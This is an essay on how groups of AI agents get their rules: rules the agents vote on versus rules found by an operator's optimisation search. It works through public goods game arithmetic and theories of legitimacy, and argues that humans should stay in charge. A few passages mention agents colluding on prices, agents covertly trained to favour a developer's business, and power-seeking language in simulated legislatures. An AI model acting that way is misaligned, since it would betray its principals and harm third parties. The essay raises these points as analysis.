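# Legitimacy and performance when AI agents choose their own rules

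## Rules for groups of AI agents, and the two ways of making them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps in an environment, using tools, memory or messages to other agents. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and a group that shares a budget, a road or a fishery needs rules that all its members follow. A group's constitution is the written set of rules it receives.

The agents bound by a constitution can write it themselves, by proposing rules and voting on them. Rules made this way are called self-made rules. Alternatively, someone outside the group can use a computer to search for rules, by trying many sets in simulation and keeping the one with the best score. Rules found this way are called optimised rules. People who call one method better may mean that it produces higher scores or that it gives the rules a better claim to be obeyed. Evidence for one of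 these claims need not support the other.

### What an agent is, and why a group of them needs rules

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts that developers build around a language model to make an agent. A profile fixes the agent's role, memory carries information from one step to the next, planning breaks a task into smaller ones, and tools let the agent search the web or run code. Agents talk to each other in ordinary language.

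Programmers explicitly wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans that older multi-agent systems worked from. In the knowledge-based systems that came before them, an engineer could add a fact or a rule to a database and it would stay there. A language model has no such database. A rule in its prompt (the text it receives before it acts) lasts only for that session, and changing the model itself means retraining it. So people who want an agent to follow a rule usually have to supply it again each session and rely on the model to act on it.

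Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, even if every agent serves its principal well, that isn't enough to govern a group.

One problem is miscoordination, where agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) afterwards. The models are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to ease such problems. Still, neither driver was incompetent. Either convention works if every driver follows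 it, and an instruction to drive safely doesn't specify which one to use.

Conflict is harder to get rid of. It occurs when agents want different things and reach an outcome that leaves at least one of them worse off than necessary, with no gain to the others. Agents that faithfully serve principals with conflicting interests will have the same conflict, and greater ability may make the outcome worse. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), an essay written with Harry Law, illustrates this with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and bring home the catch, which gives the ninety less reason to turn back next time. Reputation and law give some support to restraint among people, and the essay argues that agents don't yet have an equivalent. This thought experiment isn't evidence about any real system, but making the ninety captains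 more conscientious would plainly not solve the problem it describes.

These rules now matter in practice because groups of agents have become large. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants large swarms outlawed. His figure is a guess, but even if the real limit were a hundred times higher, people couldn't follow 10,000 agents individually, so some of the supervision has to come from the rules.

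Ordinary companies have a milder version of the problem. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, observes that one person can now direct many agents, while organisations struggle to coordinate the resulting work. Terry (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, reports that when a large technology company placed an AI agent in several of its teams, it caused breakdowns over the tacit rules for working together. New employees pick up such rules by watching, but an agent may need someone to write them down.

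### What a constitution looks like

The simplest constitution is a passage of text in every agent's prompt. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), an experiment that compares self-made with optimised rules, prints a full example. The prompt describes the game, the available actions and the agent's current wealth, and ends with the rules in force under the heading "Behavioral Guidelines (Constitution)". Each rule has a name, a passage of guidance, a one-line summary and a priority number.

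One rule that the search found is simply to contribute the maximum amount every round. A rule that agents adopted by vote requires every player to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth per round, with contributions outside that range "automatically adjusted". Nothing in the simulation adjusted them, so the agents decided for themselves how to respond to that provision. A written constitution can describe penalties, audits and refunds, but unless someone programs them into the simulation, they happen only if the agents act as though they were real.

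Developers use the same device outside experiments, though usually with a different text for each role. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from a talk by Clement Pang, whose open-source system Intent organises agents like a company of specialists. A prompt governs how each specialist behaves.

A constitution can also be code that the environment runs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a simulated fishery in which five agents write laws as short Python programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the fishery before the agents vote on it, and the environment runs every enacted law in each later round. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. Because the environment enforces a cap, agents can't disregard it as they could a sentence in their prompts.

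Writing rules as code has its own difficulties, because the code will run but may not do what the voters intended. In one of Rehm's runs, the agents enacted a law to top up the accounts of poor members, but its author forgot to take the money out of the common treasury. The environment requires transfers to balance, so it would cancel any payment that fell due. The mistake didn't show up in the trial run because no member was poor at the time. In another run, the agents voted five to none for a law that set catch limits but also recalculated the membership every round. The trial run showed all five members staying, but two rounds later the law expelled four of them.

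### Six agents and a shared pool

The public goods game is the standard model of the conflict that such rules have to manage. Each player gains by keeping tokens, but the group gains most if everyone contributes theirs. In the six-player version that Niranjani and colleagues use, each player receives 10 tokens every round and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six players, whether or not they contributed.

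If a player contributes c tokens and the whole group contributes C, that player earns

10 − c + (1.5 × C) / 6.

A player who contributes a token therefore gets back 1.5 / 6 = 0.25 tokens, a loss of 0.75, while the group as a whole gets back 1.5. This gap between the private and common return creates the dilemma, which exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players.

If all six players contribute everything, the pool holds 60 tokens and grows to 90, and each player gets 15. If one player keeps its 10 tokens instead, the pool holds 50 and grows to 75, and each player gets 12.5. The free-rider also has the 10 tokens it kept, so it ends with 22.5. The table shows the payoffs for every possible number of full contributors when the remaining players contribute nothing.

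| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – | 90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 60 |

A player earns 7.5 more by keeping its tokens than by contributing them all, whatever the others do. Once three players have stopped contributing, those who still contribute earn less than they would if nobody did.

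When the six agents in the experiment govern themselves, they begin with no rules. Every ten rounds, each agent may propose up to two amendments, and an amendment passes if it wins a majority of the votes cast. One typical rule is a minimum contribution of 7 tokens. If everyone contributes exactly 7, each agent earns 13.5, compared with 10 if no one cooperates. But if one agent contributes nothing while the others each contribute 7, it earns 18.75 and the others earn 11.75 each.

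The alternative is to give the six agents rules found by a search, which also starts with no rules. A language model drafts candidate sets of rules, a computer simulates the game under each, and the higher-scoring candidates become the starting point for further drafts. The agents then receive the best set and have no say in it. Here it required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens, which yields 15 each if they all comply. An agent also gains more by breaking this rule (7.5 tokens) than by breaking the minimum of 7 (5.25 tokens).

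Either group could try to remove the temptation to free-ride through costly punishment, in which a player spends its own tokens to reduce another player's. In this game, each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. If one player free-rides and each of the five contributors spends 1 token to punish it, the free-rider loses 15 and ends with 7.5, half of what it would have earned by contributing. Three tokens in total would have been enough to make free-riding pay less than contributing.

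Punishing the free-rider leaves each contributor with 11.5 instead of 12.5, and the group's total falls from 85 to 65. Punishment is therefore worthwhile only if the threat of it prevents enough free-riding later. Each contributor would also rather leave the expense to the other four, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. A fine that the environment collects avoids this problem because no player has to pay to impose it, but somebody has to build and run the collection system.

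### What "better" can mean

Someone choosing between a vote and a search, or judging a claim that one is better than the other, faces several questions, and the answers can differ for the same rule.

- Does the rule give good results? That depends on who does the measuring, and of what. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if the fishery lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. The run in which a law expelled four of the five agents met that standard. There are also settings where successful cooperation among agents is the harm, as when sellers in a market collude on prices.
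- Do the agents obey it? Compliance means doing what a rule requires when breaking it would pay. An agent that contributes 7 tokens because it would have done so anyway tells us little about the rule.
- Does it keep working when conditions change? If the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75, six agents that went on contributing everything would get 7.5 tokens each, less than the 10 they started with. A rule can be excellent for the game that its makers had in view and harmful in the next one.
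- Does it leave humans in charge? The principals need to be able to understand the rules, refuse them and replace them. Agents that vote may adopt something their principals would have rejected. With a search, people choose the score, but they may not foresee which rules will do well on it.
- Did its maker have the right to make it? A vote looks like the natural source of such a right. That holds for human citizens on many accounts of legitimacy, but whether a language model's vote can confer authority on anything is in dispute.

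The last question is about who makes a rule, while the others are mostly about its content. Experiments on AI agents tend to change both at once. In the example above, the voting group must contribute at least 7, and the other group is ordered to contribute 10. If the second group earns more, the reason may be that 10 is a better number than 7. Agents might also treat a rule they made differently from one made by someone else, but this comparison can't show whether they do, because no two groups received the same rule from different authors.

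## What gives a rule authority, and whether AI agents can give it

A rule has authority over someone when its origin gives them a reason to follow it, apart from any merit in what it requires. If a landlord and a stranger both tell a tenant to keep the hallway clear, the advice is equally good, but only the landlord may have the right to insist on it. Philosophers and political scientists developed theories of legitimacy, mostly for human states, to explain where such a right comes from. Applying these theories to AI agents therefore means checking whether agents have whatever gives human votes and agreements their force.

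A search returns a text, which becomes a rule when a person or company decides that the agents must follow it, so the search itself can't be a rule-maker in this sense. The comparison is therefore between agents who adopt a rule by vote and an operator who adopts one because it scored well.

### The right to make rules, and the belief that someone has it

Normative legitimacy is a rule-maker's actual right to make rules for others. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people who must follow the rules, that the rule-maker had this right. The sociologist Max Weber studied perceived legitimacy. He considered a regime legitimate when its subjects regarded its claim to rule as valid, and he traced this belief to tradition, a leader's charisma and legal procedure. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their view of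 the police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. Such findings help explain why people obey, but they don't establish that a ruler has the right to rule, since a usurper can use propaganda to convince people that he does.

Experiments with agents can easily separate perceived legitimacy from the right to rule. An experimenter can tell six agents that they voted for a rule when a search found it. If they then obey it more, perceived legitimacy, or something that affects behaviour in the same way, has increased, but nobody has acquired a right to rule. This result wouldn't be very surprising, because language models learn from human writing, in which people often respect the outcome of a vote.

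Agents can also come to treat something as an authority without anyone planning it. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a philosophical essay, discusses a study by the AI evaluator METR in which initially isolated agents formed relations with one another. The agents came to reason about a body called the Board as an authority above them, and it persisted across individual runs. The essay calls this de facto authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a usage in which a de facto authority claims a right to rule and people largely go along with it, whether or not it has that right.

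Normative legitimacy has weaker and stronger forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of authority separates three things that political authorities typically claim: a justification for issuing and enforcing directives, the power to impose duties on people by issuing directives, and a right to rule that those people would wrong the authority by violating.

An operator who programs a catch limit into a simulated fishery may only need to be justified in enforcing it, because the software blocks the excess catch whether or not the agents have a duty to obey. If agents are tools, the operator's authority over them consists only of justified enforcement. Stronger claims, such as that the rule creates a duty to obey, matter when the rule also binds people or if agents can have duties.

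The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, through which decisions reflect what the people want, and output legitimacy comes from solving the people's problems effectively. Both presuppose a people. Rules that agents vote for therefore have input legitimacy only if the agents belong to the people whose wishes count, and rules found by search have output legitimacy only if the score measures somebody's actual problems. In the six-player game, the searched rule yields more tokens than the voted minimum if everyone complies. This favours the searched rule if the tokens stand for something that matters to someone.

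### Consent to a rule, and consent to a way of making rules

John Locke gave the classic argument for consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so one person can come under another's political power only by agreeing to it. Those who agree to form a community also agree to let the majority decide for it, because a community that needed everyone's agreement on every question could hardly act. For Locke, a majority vote therefore gets its authority from an earlier agreement to join.

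Hardly anyone remembers joining a state, but Locke argued that people consent tacitly, for instance by owning land in a country or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume objected in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defends the demand for consent by distinguishing a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is a good thing to have, and legitimate if it has a right to rule the particular people it rules, which depends on its dealings with them. A state's virtues don't give it rights over people who never agreed to anything, just as an excellent business has no right to charge people who never became its customers. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality and Anarchist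 Scepticism*, describes Simmons as an anarchist for whom respect for autonomy is fundamental and voluntary acts can make authority legitimate. Few people have performed such acts, so few states are legitimate on this view.

Under Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy, the search's high score counts only toward justification. A rule to contribute all 10 tokens could make every agent better off even if its author had no right to impose it. Rules that agents make themselves have a better claim to legitimacy only if the agents agreed to belong to the group. Hume described a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. An agent in an experiment has even less choice, because someone started it up inside the game and it has no way to leave. Voting on an amendment doesn't show that an agent agreed to belong, either. An agent that votes against a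 minimum contribution and loses hasn't agreed to the minimum or to majority rule.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), put the demand for agreement at a different level. They asked what voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group of N members, if passing a decision takes K votes. Let E(K) be the costs a member expects from decisions that others pass against its wishes. These fall as K rises, and reach zero when K = N, because every member then has a veto. Let D(K) be the cost of reaching agreement. It rises with K, and rises steeply near unanimity because each member can hold out for special terms. The member wants the K that minimises

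E(K) + D(K).

A group may need only a simple majority for minor matters but something closer to unanimity where a bad decision could be ruinous. Everyone can agree on these thresholds in advance, since nobody yet knows which votes they will lose. Buchanan and Tullock therefore ask for unanimous agreement on the constitution, which may then allow later decisions to pass with less.

Agents exchange proposals quickly, which might lower D(K) and favour a higher threshold than the majority rule in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, but speed wouldn't stop an agent from holding out. The argument also applies to searches. Six agents could unanimously approve a search before they knew its result, just as they could approve majority voting before they knew how the votes would go. If the rule the search finds is reliably enforced, each agent can expect to earn more than it would without cooperation,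 so all six have the same reason to accept. Unanimity at the constitutional level therefore doesn't favour searching over voting, or voting over searching. The argument does assume that the members' agreement carries some weight and that only the members are affected. Sellers can unanimously agree to fix prices, for example, but this harms their customers, who weren't part of the agreement.

### Equal say among people who disagree

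Other philosophers, including Thomas Christiano, think that a fair vote can bind people who never consented to it. Christiano (2011) sketches the argument of his earlier book in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*. He holds that the purpose of political society is to establish justice among its members, which he takes to require advancing their interests equally. The members disagree about how to do that, and each has a fundamental interest in having their own judgement about justice respected. Treating them as equals according to somebody's theory therefore isn't enough, because those who reject the theory will see only somebody else's opinion. They have to be able to see that society is treating them as equals, a requirement that Christiano calls public equality.

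An equal say in making the law meets this requirement, because even those who lose the vote can see that their judgement counted as much as anyone else's. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that someone who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals.

Jeremy Waldron reached a similar conclusion in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that politics arises when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. In his view, majority voting treats their disagreement respectfully because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's. But he is more hostile than Christiano to courts that overrule elected legislatures.

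Christiano's principle both supports voting and limits it. An assembly that clearly violates its members' democratic or liberal rights destroys the public equality that gave it authority. Christiano thinks a legislature's decision to bar one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two has no weight at all, even though the loss to that citizen is small. A court may strike the decision down if the court reliably catches such cases and leaves other legislation alone. In Rehm's fishery, a law expelled four of the agents who had voted for it. They didn't realise what the code would do, so this wasn't the knowing violation that Christiano describes. But even if the agents had been people who understood the law, a unanimous vote would not have given it authority.

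Christiano's argument works best where members have roughly equal stakes. He thinks members of modern states often do, because so much of everyone's life depends on the same laws, courts, schools and public services. A token game can give its players exactly equal stakes, but agents working for different principals may have unequal ones, for example when one acts for the owner of a single boat and another for the owner of a fleet.

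The argument also depends on disagreement about goals. If all six agents in a game want to maximise tokens and differ only over which contribution will do so, simulation may settle the question, leaving little reason to vote. Real groups rarely have such a simple goal. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that people variously understand fairness as equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort or respect for an established hierarchy, and it treats such disagreements as permanent. Someone would have to pick one of these meanings before searching for the fairest rule, and those who prefer another could reasonably object that they had no say in the choice.

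### Procedures that tend to get things right

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that part of the value of democratic procedures must be that they tend to produce better decisions than chance. If only fairness mattered, he reasons, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since it gives every side the same chance, yet almost nobody would accept laws made by coin toss.

Estlund denies that this leads to rule by experts, because knowing the right answer doesn't give someone authority over others. Political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Democracy can pass this test if it does better than chance at reaching the right decisions and nobody has to concede that someone else is their superior. A law made by such a procedure has authority even when it is mistaken.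 Similarly, people who think a jury's verdict is wrong still have a duty not to carry out a sentence of their own.

An operator could use Estlund's argument to defend choosing rules by search. If one set of rules does better across many simulated games, the evidence that it beats chance may be more convincing than anyone's faith in a vote among agents. But reasonable people would also have to accept the score as a measure of what they care about. Under Rehm's main measure, for instance, a run counted as a success despite that expulsion. Someone who cares about membership could reasonably reject that measure, and a more powerful search wouldn't answer the objection.

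Joseph Raz makes good results even more central. He starts *The Problem of Authority* with the puzzle of how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve their subjects. Under his main test, the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate if its subjects would comply better with reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons themselves. When an authority passes this test, its directive replaces the subject's own weighing of those reasons. A patient who averages the doctor's dose with their own guess loses some of the benefit of the doctor's knowledge. Raz limits the test to matters on which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.

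A rule-maker can have authority because it knows more, or because it can solve a problem that people can't solve separately. Drivers already have reason to clear a path for an ambulance, and a rule requiring them all to pull over to the same side helps each of them do it, whoever wrote the rule. Optimised rules seem well suited to this kind of authority, which doesn't require a vote by those subject to the rules.

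Suppose an agent in the public goods game has no reason to act except to maximise its own tokens, and the others will contribute everything regardless. It earns more by keeping its tokens than by obeying the rule, so obeying makes it worse at doing what it has reason to do, and the rule fails Raz's test. The rule passes only if the agent has some further reason to care about the group, or if its disobedience would lead to punishment or less cooperation from the others. A high average score for the group doesn't show that either condition holds. This kind of authority also lasts only as long as the rule helps, so Raz's argument for obeying would no longer hold if the multiplier fell so low that contributing left everyone poorer.

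Several philosophers think Raz leaves out something essential to authority. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the normal justification thesis offers reasons of the wrong kind. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions than by relying on their own judgement, yet they don't wrong the adviser by ignoring them. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Andrei Marmor, in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, accepts that sound decisions matter but thinks a public authority's legitimacy also depends on the fairness of its procedure. Raz held that democracy is justified only if it generally leads to good government. If he is right, the authority of a vote among agents depends on how its results compare with those of the search.

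### Ostrom's practical case for participation

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, reached her views on participation by studying farmers, herders and fishers who shared a resource. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) recounts that most people at the time expected such resources to need either private owners or a central government. Ostrom found that some communities had governed themselves successfully.

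In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom listed eight features that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to share. One, which she called collective-choice arrangements, was that most of the people affected by the everyday rules could take part in changing them. Her reason was practical. People who use an irrigation canal every week know things that outside officials often don't, such as when the water runs low and which neighbours are at the far end, so they can fit the rules to local conditions and adjust them as conditions change.

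Participation wasn't enough on its own. Ostrom noted that people who had helped write good rules would still be tempted to break them, and that the lasting communities also monitored behaviour and punished violations, usually mildly at first. Her cases were settled communities whose members expected to deal with each other for years, unlike agents that run for an afternoon.

Whether Ostrom's argument carries over depends mostly on who has the relevant knowledge. In the token game, the agents know nothing about the payoffs that the simulation lacks, so their participation would add little. Agents that handle real orders or equipment may notice things that nobody put into a simulation. An operator could record what they notice and run the search again, which would use their knowledge without giving them a vote. That might be enough for Ostrom's purposes if the operator listened and reacted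 quickly. If agents are owed respect, it wouldn't be enough for Christiano or Waldron, who think the vote itself shows respect.

### Whether an agent's vote counts

Consent and equal say support self-made rules only if the agents' agreement or judgement counts in its own right. One reason to doubt that it does is that the voters may all be copies of one model. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, notes that familiar economic institutions suit agents who have private minds, learn skills individually and each persist as one person. Engineered agents may have none of these traits. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, see a similar problem for "one person, one vote", because an AI system that can split into identical duplicates and merge them again has no obvious number of members. If every running copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most computing power gets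 the most votes.

Copies also weaken the argument that voting tends to find the right answer. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two rules. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of five independent voters picks it about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. If the voters are copies that always vote alike, the majority's chance stays at 60% however many there are.

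One reply is that copies of a model needn't vote alike, because they may have different memories, see different information and work for different principals. Similarity doesn't disqualify human voters either, since identical twins get a vote each. But copies of a model, unlike twins, can be made in large numbers just before a vote, so the reply is stronger where something outside the group fixes the number of seats. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes a cap on AI's share of the total voting power in online organisations whose members vote through a blockchain. With 75 human votes and a cap of one quarter, agents' votes would count for at most 25, however many agents there were. The cap would prevent agents' votes from outnumbering human votes, but the agents' votes still might not represent anyone.

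A second doubt concerns where the agents' preferences come from. Developers train a model to have certain values and dispositions, and whoever writes its prompt can change its behaviour further. A vote by such agents may therefore reflect the developer's wishes while appearing to have majority support. *Toward Web 4.0* also warns that if AI agents gain enough votes, the outcomes may reflect what a few model operators want.

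Having a say in a decision requires a recognised power to decide, not just influence over the result. *On Having an Equal Say* gives the example of an expert witness whose testimony determines the outcome of a trial. The verdict still belongs to the jurors, because only they have that power. Jurors also need protection from illicit influence, or their power would exist in name only. An agent whose prompt tells it how to vote lacks that protection. Its consent is doubtful for the same reason, since an agent's agreement means little if someone trained it to agree.

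Parents, schools and advertisers shape human preferences too, and people don't think a good upbringing invalidates a vote. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to be honest and considerate hasn't thereby chosen a catch limit, and the agents may still have to work one out from what they know. But a developer has more control than any parent, because it can change all copies at once and test the change before the vote. It may also profit from the result. It seems reasonable to give the vote less weight the more closely the training or prompt bears on the question being decided, and none if the developer picked the answer.

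The third doubt is whether agents have interests or claims that a vote could protect. Christiano's theory starts from people's interests, including their interest in having their judgement respected. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and there is no agreement on whether an AI system could be sentient.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that sentience is the wrong test for political standing. They start from John Rawls's idea that a full member of society needs two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Neither seems to require feelings, so a non-sentient AI system could in principle have both and be a person. They don't think today's systems have these powers. Language models can analyse moral questions well, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find them "deeply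 inconstant" in acting on what they understand. A person also exercises the moral powers over a complete life, and a model instance may last only minutes. Future systems might acquire the powers if developers deliberately built them to.

In their paper on personhood, Leibo and colleagues describe it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer, and can split up, to solve practical problems. They reject the search for a property that makes something a person. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owners are out of reach, even though the ship is not conscious. An AI agent with no traceable owner could similarly be liable for harm without having a vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage". Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), also separate legal responsibility from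 political standing. They discuss registering agents and perhaps giving them legal personhood like a corporation's, so that they could sue and be sued in their own names. Corporations in many countries have that status but do not vote in elections.

None of these views implies that today's agents have a right to vote on their rules, but they would disagree about a system with the two moral powers, if one existed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that such a system would have valid claims on society whether or not society found it convenient to recognise them. They don't conclude that it should have the same rights as a human, and they leave open how many votes it would get. Leibo and colleagues hold that there is no prior fact about its claims for the community to recognise, and that withholding the vote should be judged like any other arrangement, by how well it worked. Adam Bales and Iason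 Gabriel (2026), whom Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite, focus instead on how a society should handle its disagreement about AI consciousness, and emphasise deliberation and seeking consensus.

The last doubt is that the rules agents vote on affect humans who have no vote, and this would remain true even if the agents were full persons. A fleet's agents might unanimously adopt a rule that empties a fishing ground that a village depends on. *The Hermon Moment* argues that designers and deployers share responsibility towards the people their work makes vulnerable, even when agents act together in ways that nobody intended. It concludes that anyone proposing another such experiment owes the people it could affect a justification for running it.

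Human clubs and companies make rules without consulting everyone they affect, so a rule doesn't always lack authority just because outsiders had no vote on it. But these groups normally act within laws that the outsiders had some part in making. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law has a special claim to legitimacy because the political community writes it, and proposes moving consequential rules for AI from companies to public forums that people already trust. On this argument, good performance alone wouldn't give a company's rules authority over the public. This objection applies equally to an operator who installs a rule found by search and to agents who vote for their own rules.

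A similar dispute concerns the documents that companies write to shape their models. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines an AI constitution as a description of an AI system's intended values and behaviour. He helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, though he speaks only for himself. Claude's constitution differs from the rulebook of a group of agents because Anthropic uses it mainly to create and grade training data. Carlsmith thinks it may be better seen as a guide to raising the model than as a law.

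Critics take the political meaning of "constitution" more seriously. A commentary in Lawfare observes that the governed have not consented to such documents through any democratic process. *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that Claude's document is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Carlsmith agrees that such documents need outside oversight. He trusts elected governments more than focus groups or expert panels, but adds that even full involvement by American democracy would leave out most of the people whose lives are at stake.

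In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic at least ask the latest version of Claude Opus about any change, and say so publicly if it overrides the answer. Asking the model could be useful even if its opinion has no authority, because its answer might reveal a problem. But this wouldn't satisfy the critics, who want the public to have a say.

### Votes cast on a principal's behalf

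Agents' votes can carry authority without the agents having any of their own. A boat owner may decide, within the law, how much to fish, and may authorise an agent to decide instead. If a hundred owners each authorise an agent to vote on a catch limit, and the agents vote for one, the limit binds the owners because they used their own authority through a representative. Shareholders do the same when they send a proxy to a meeting, and the proxy needs no shares or interest in the company.

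This makes some of the earlier difficulties easier to resolve. It no longer matters whether agents have interests. An owner who starts ten more copies of an agent gains no extra votes if the group counts principals, although the principals still have to agree whether a fleet owner gets one vote or one for each boat. When a developer shapes agents' preferences, the question becomes whether the agents still represent their principals faithfully. Agents secretly trained to favour the developer's business would be like lawyers taking instructions from the other side. The village that depends on the fishing ground is no better off, since it never had an agent at the meeting.

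Much then depends on what each principal authorised. An instruction to manage a boat's fishing plausibly covers voting on next week's quota, but much less clearly covers agreeing to a system of fines or a procedure for expelling members. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between a developer and a model as an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance what the model should do in every situation. A principal's instructions have the same gaps. An agent may guess correctly what the principal would want in those cases, but the principal still hasn't authorised the choice. The more a vote would change the principal's own rights, the less reason there is to treat a general instruction as consent.

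Delegation also gives no special advantage to rules that agents make for themselves. The same hundred owners could authorise an operator to run a search and install the winning rule, and that rule would have as much authority over them as one their agents had voted for. Its authority would depend on which method the owners agreed to and whether they understood it. If future agents had claims of their own, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think possible, the owners' permission would no longer be enough to give a rule authority.

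When all the agents work for one principal, the principal has the right to set their rules without a vote. A company can still let its agents vote if that produces better rules or makes the agents follow them more reliably, but those reasons concern results rather than authority. When agents work for rival companies, however, no company can impose a rule on the others' agents merely by showing that the rule scored well.

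## Letting the agents propose and vote on their own rules

A group of agents needs a procedure for making its own rules. In the experiments so far, the experimenter has supplied it, deciding who may propose a rule, what the voters see and how many must agree. These choices can change which rules the agents adopt, even when the agents and their situation stay the same.

Simulated agents governed themselves before language models could write laws. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis considered computer systems whose parts compete for scarce resources without a central controller. They treated such a system as a commons and translated Ostrom's principles into formal rules for software. They cared more about creating a mechanism that would last than about finding the best distribution of resources, because they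 expected the parts to make mistakes, some of them deliberate.

In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) describe agents that share a many-seated bicycle, which they pedal towards rewards and away from a threat that can destroy it. The agents must agree on how to choose a leader, divide what they collect, check for slacking and exclude a member. If they decide to vote, they must also pick a voting method. Reaching these agreements takes time and communication, so Scott and colleagues suggest that the agents agree beforehand on rules that narrow the options, ideally to one, and then skip the debate. Each rule in their system is a table of numbers with a few settings, whereas a language model can write a rule that no programmer thought of, which makes the procedure for adopting it more important.

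### From proposal to repeal

The first design choice is who may propose rules. In GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulated fishery that Rehm built, each of the five agents may propose one law per round or pass. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) requires every agent to propose a rule in every round. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a society of 17 agents in which four elected legislators do most of the lawmaking and ten citizens watch between elections. Whoever controls proposals has power even where everyone votes, because voters can choose only among the rules put to them.

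The agents may then debate. Rehm's agents discuss possible laws before anyone drafts one. Srinivasan and Patapati tested different kinds of debate. They gave their agents elaborate life stories, with traumas and hidden agendas, and put them through ten legislative sessions that included a budget crisis and a water shortage. With a minimal charter and free debate, the agents enacted 2 policies on average. The average rose to 6 when their prompts contained a fuller charter, with instructions to include minorities, state trade-offs and put public welfare first. It rose to 9 when an AI mediator also summarised the arguments and suggested compromises. Across these three setups, a score for power-seeking language fell from 1.85 to 0.92 and then to 0.45.

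That score comes from software that scans speeches and bills for certain kinds of statement, such as a call to suspend civil liberties. Agents prompted to talk about public welfare could therefore score better without behaving better. Srinivasan and Patapati also ran only a small number of simulations for each arrangement. If the result holds up, it would weaken the case for self-government, because the agents legislated more smoothly with a charter and a mediator that the experimenters had supplied.

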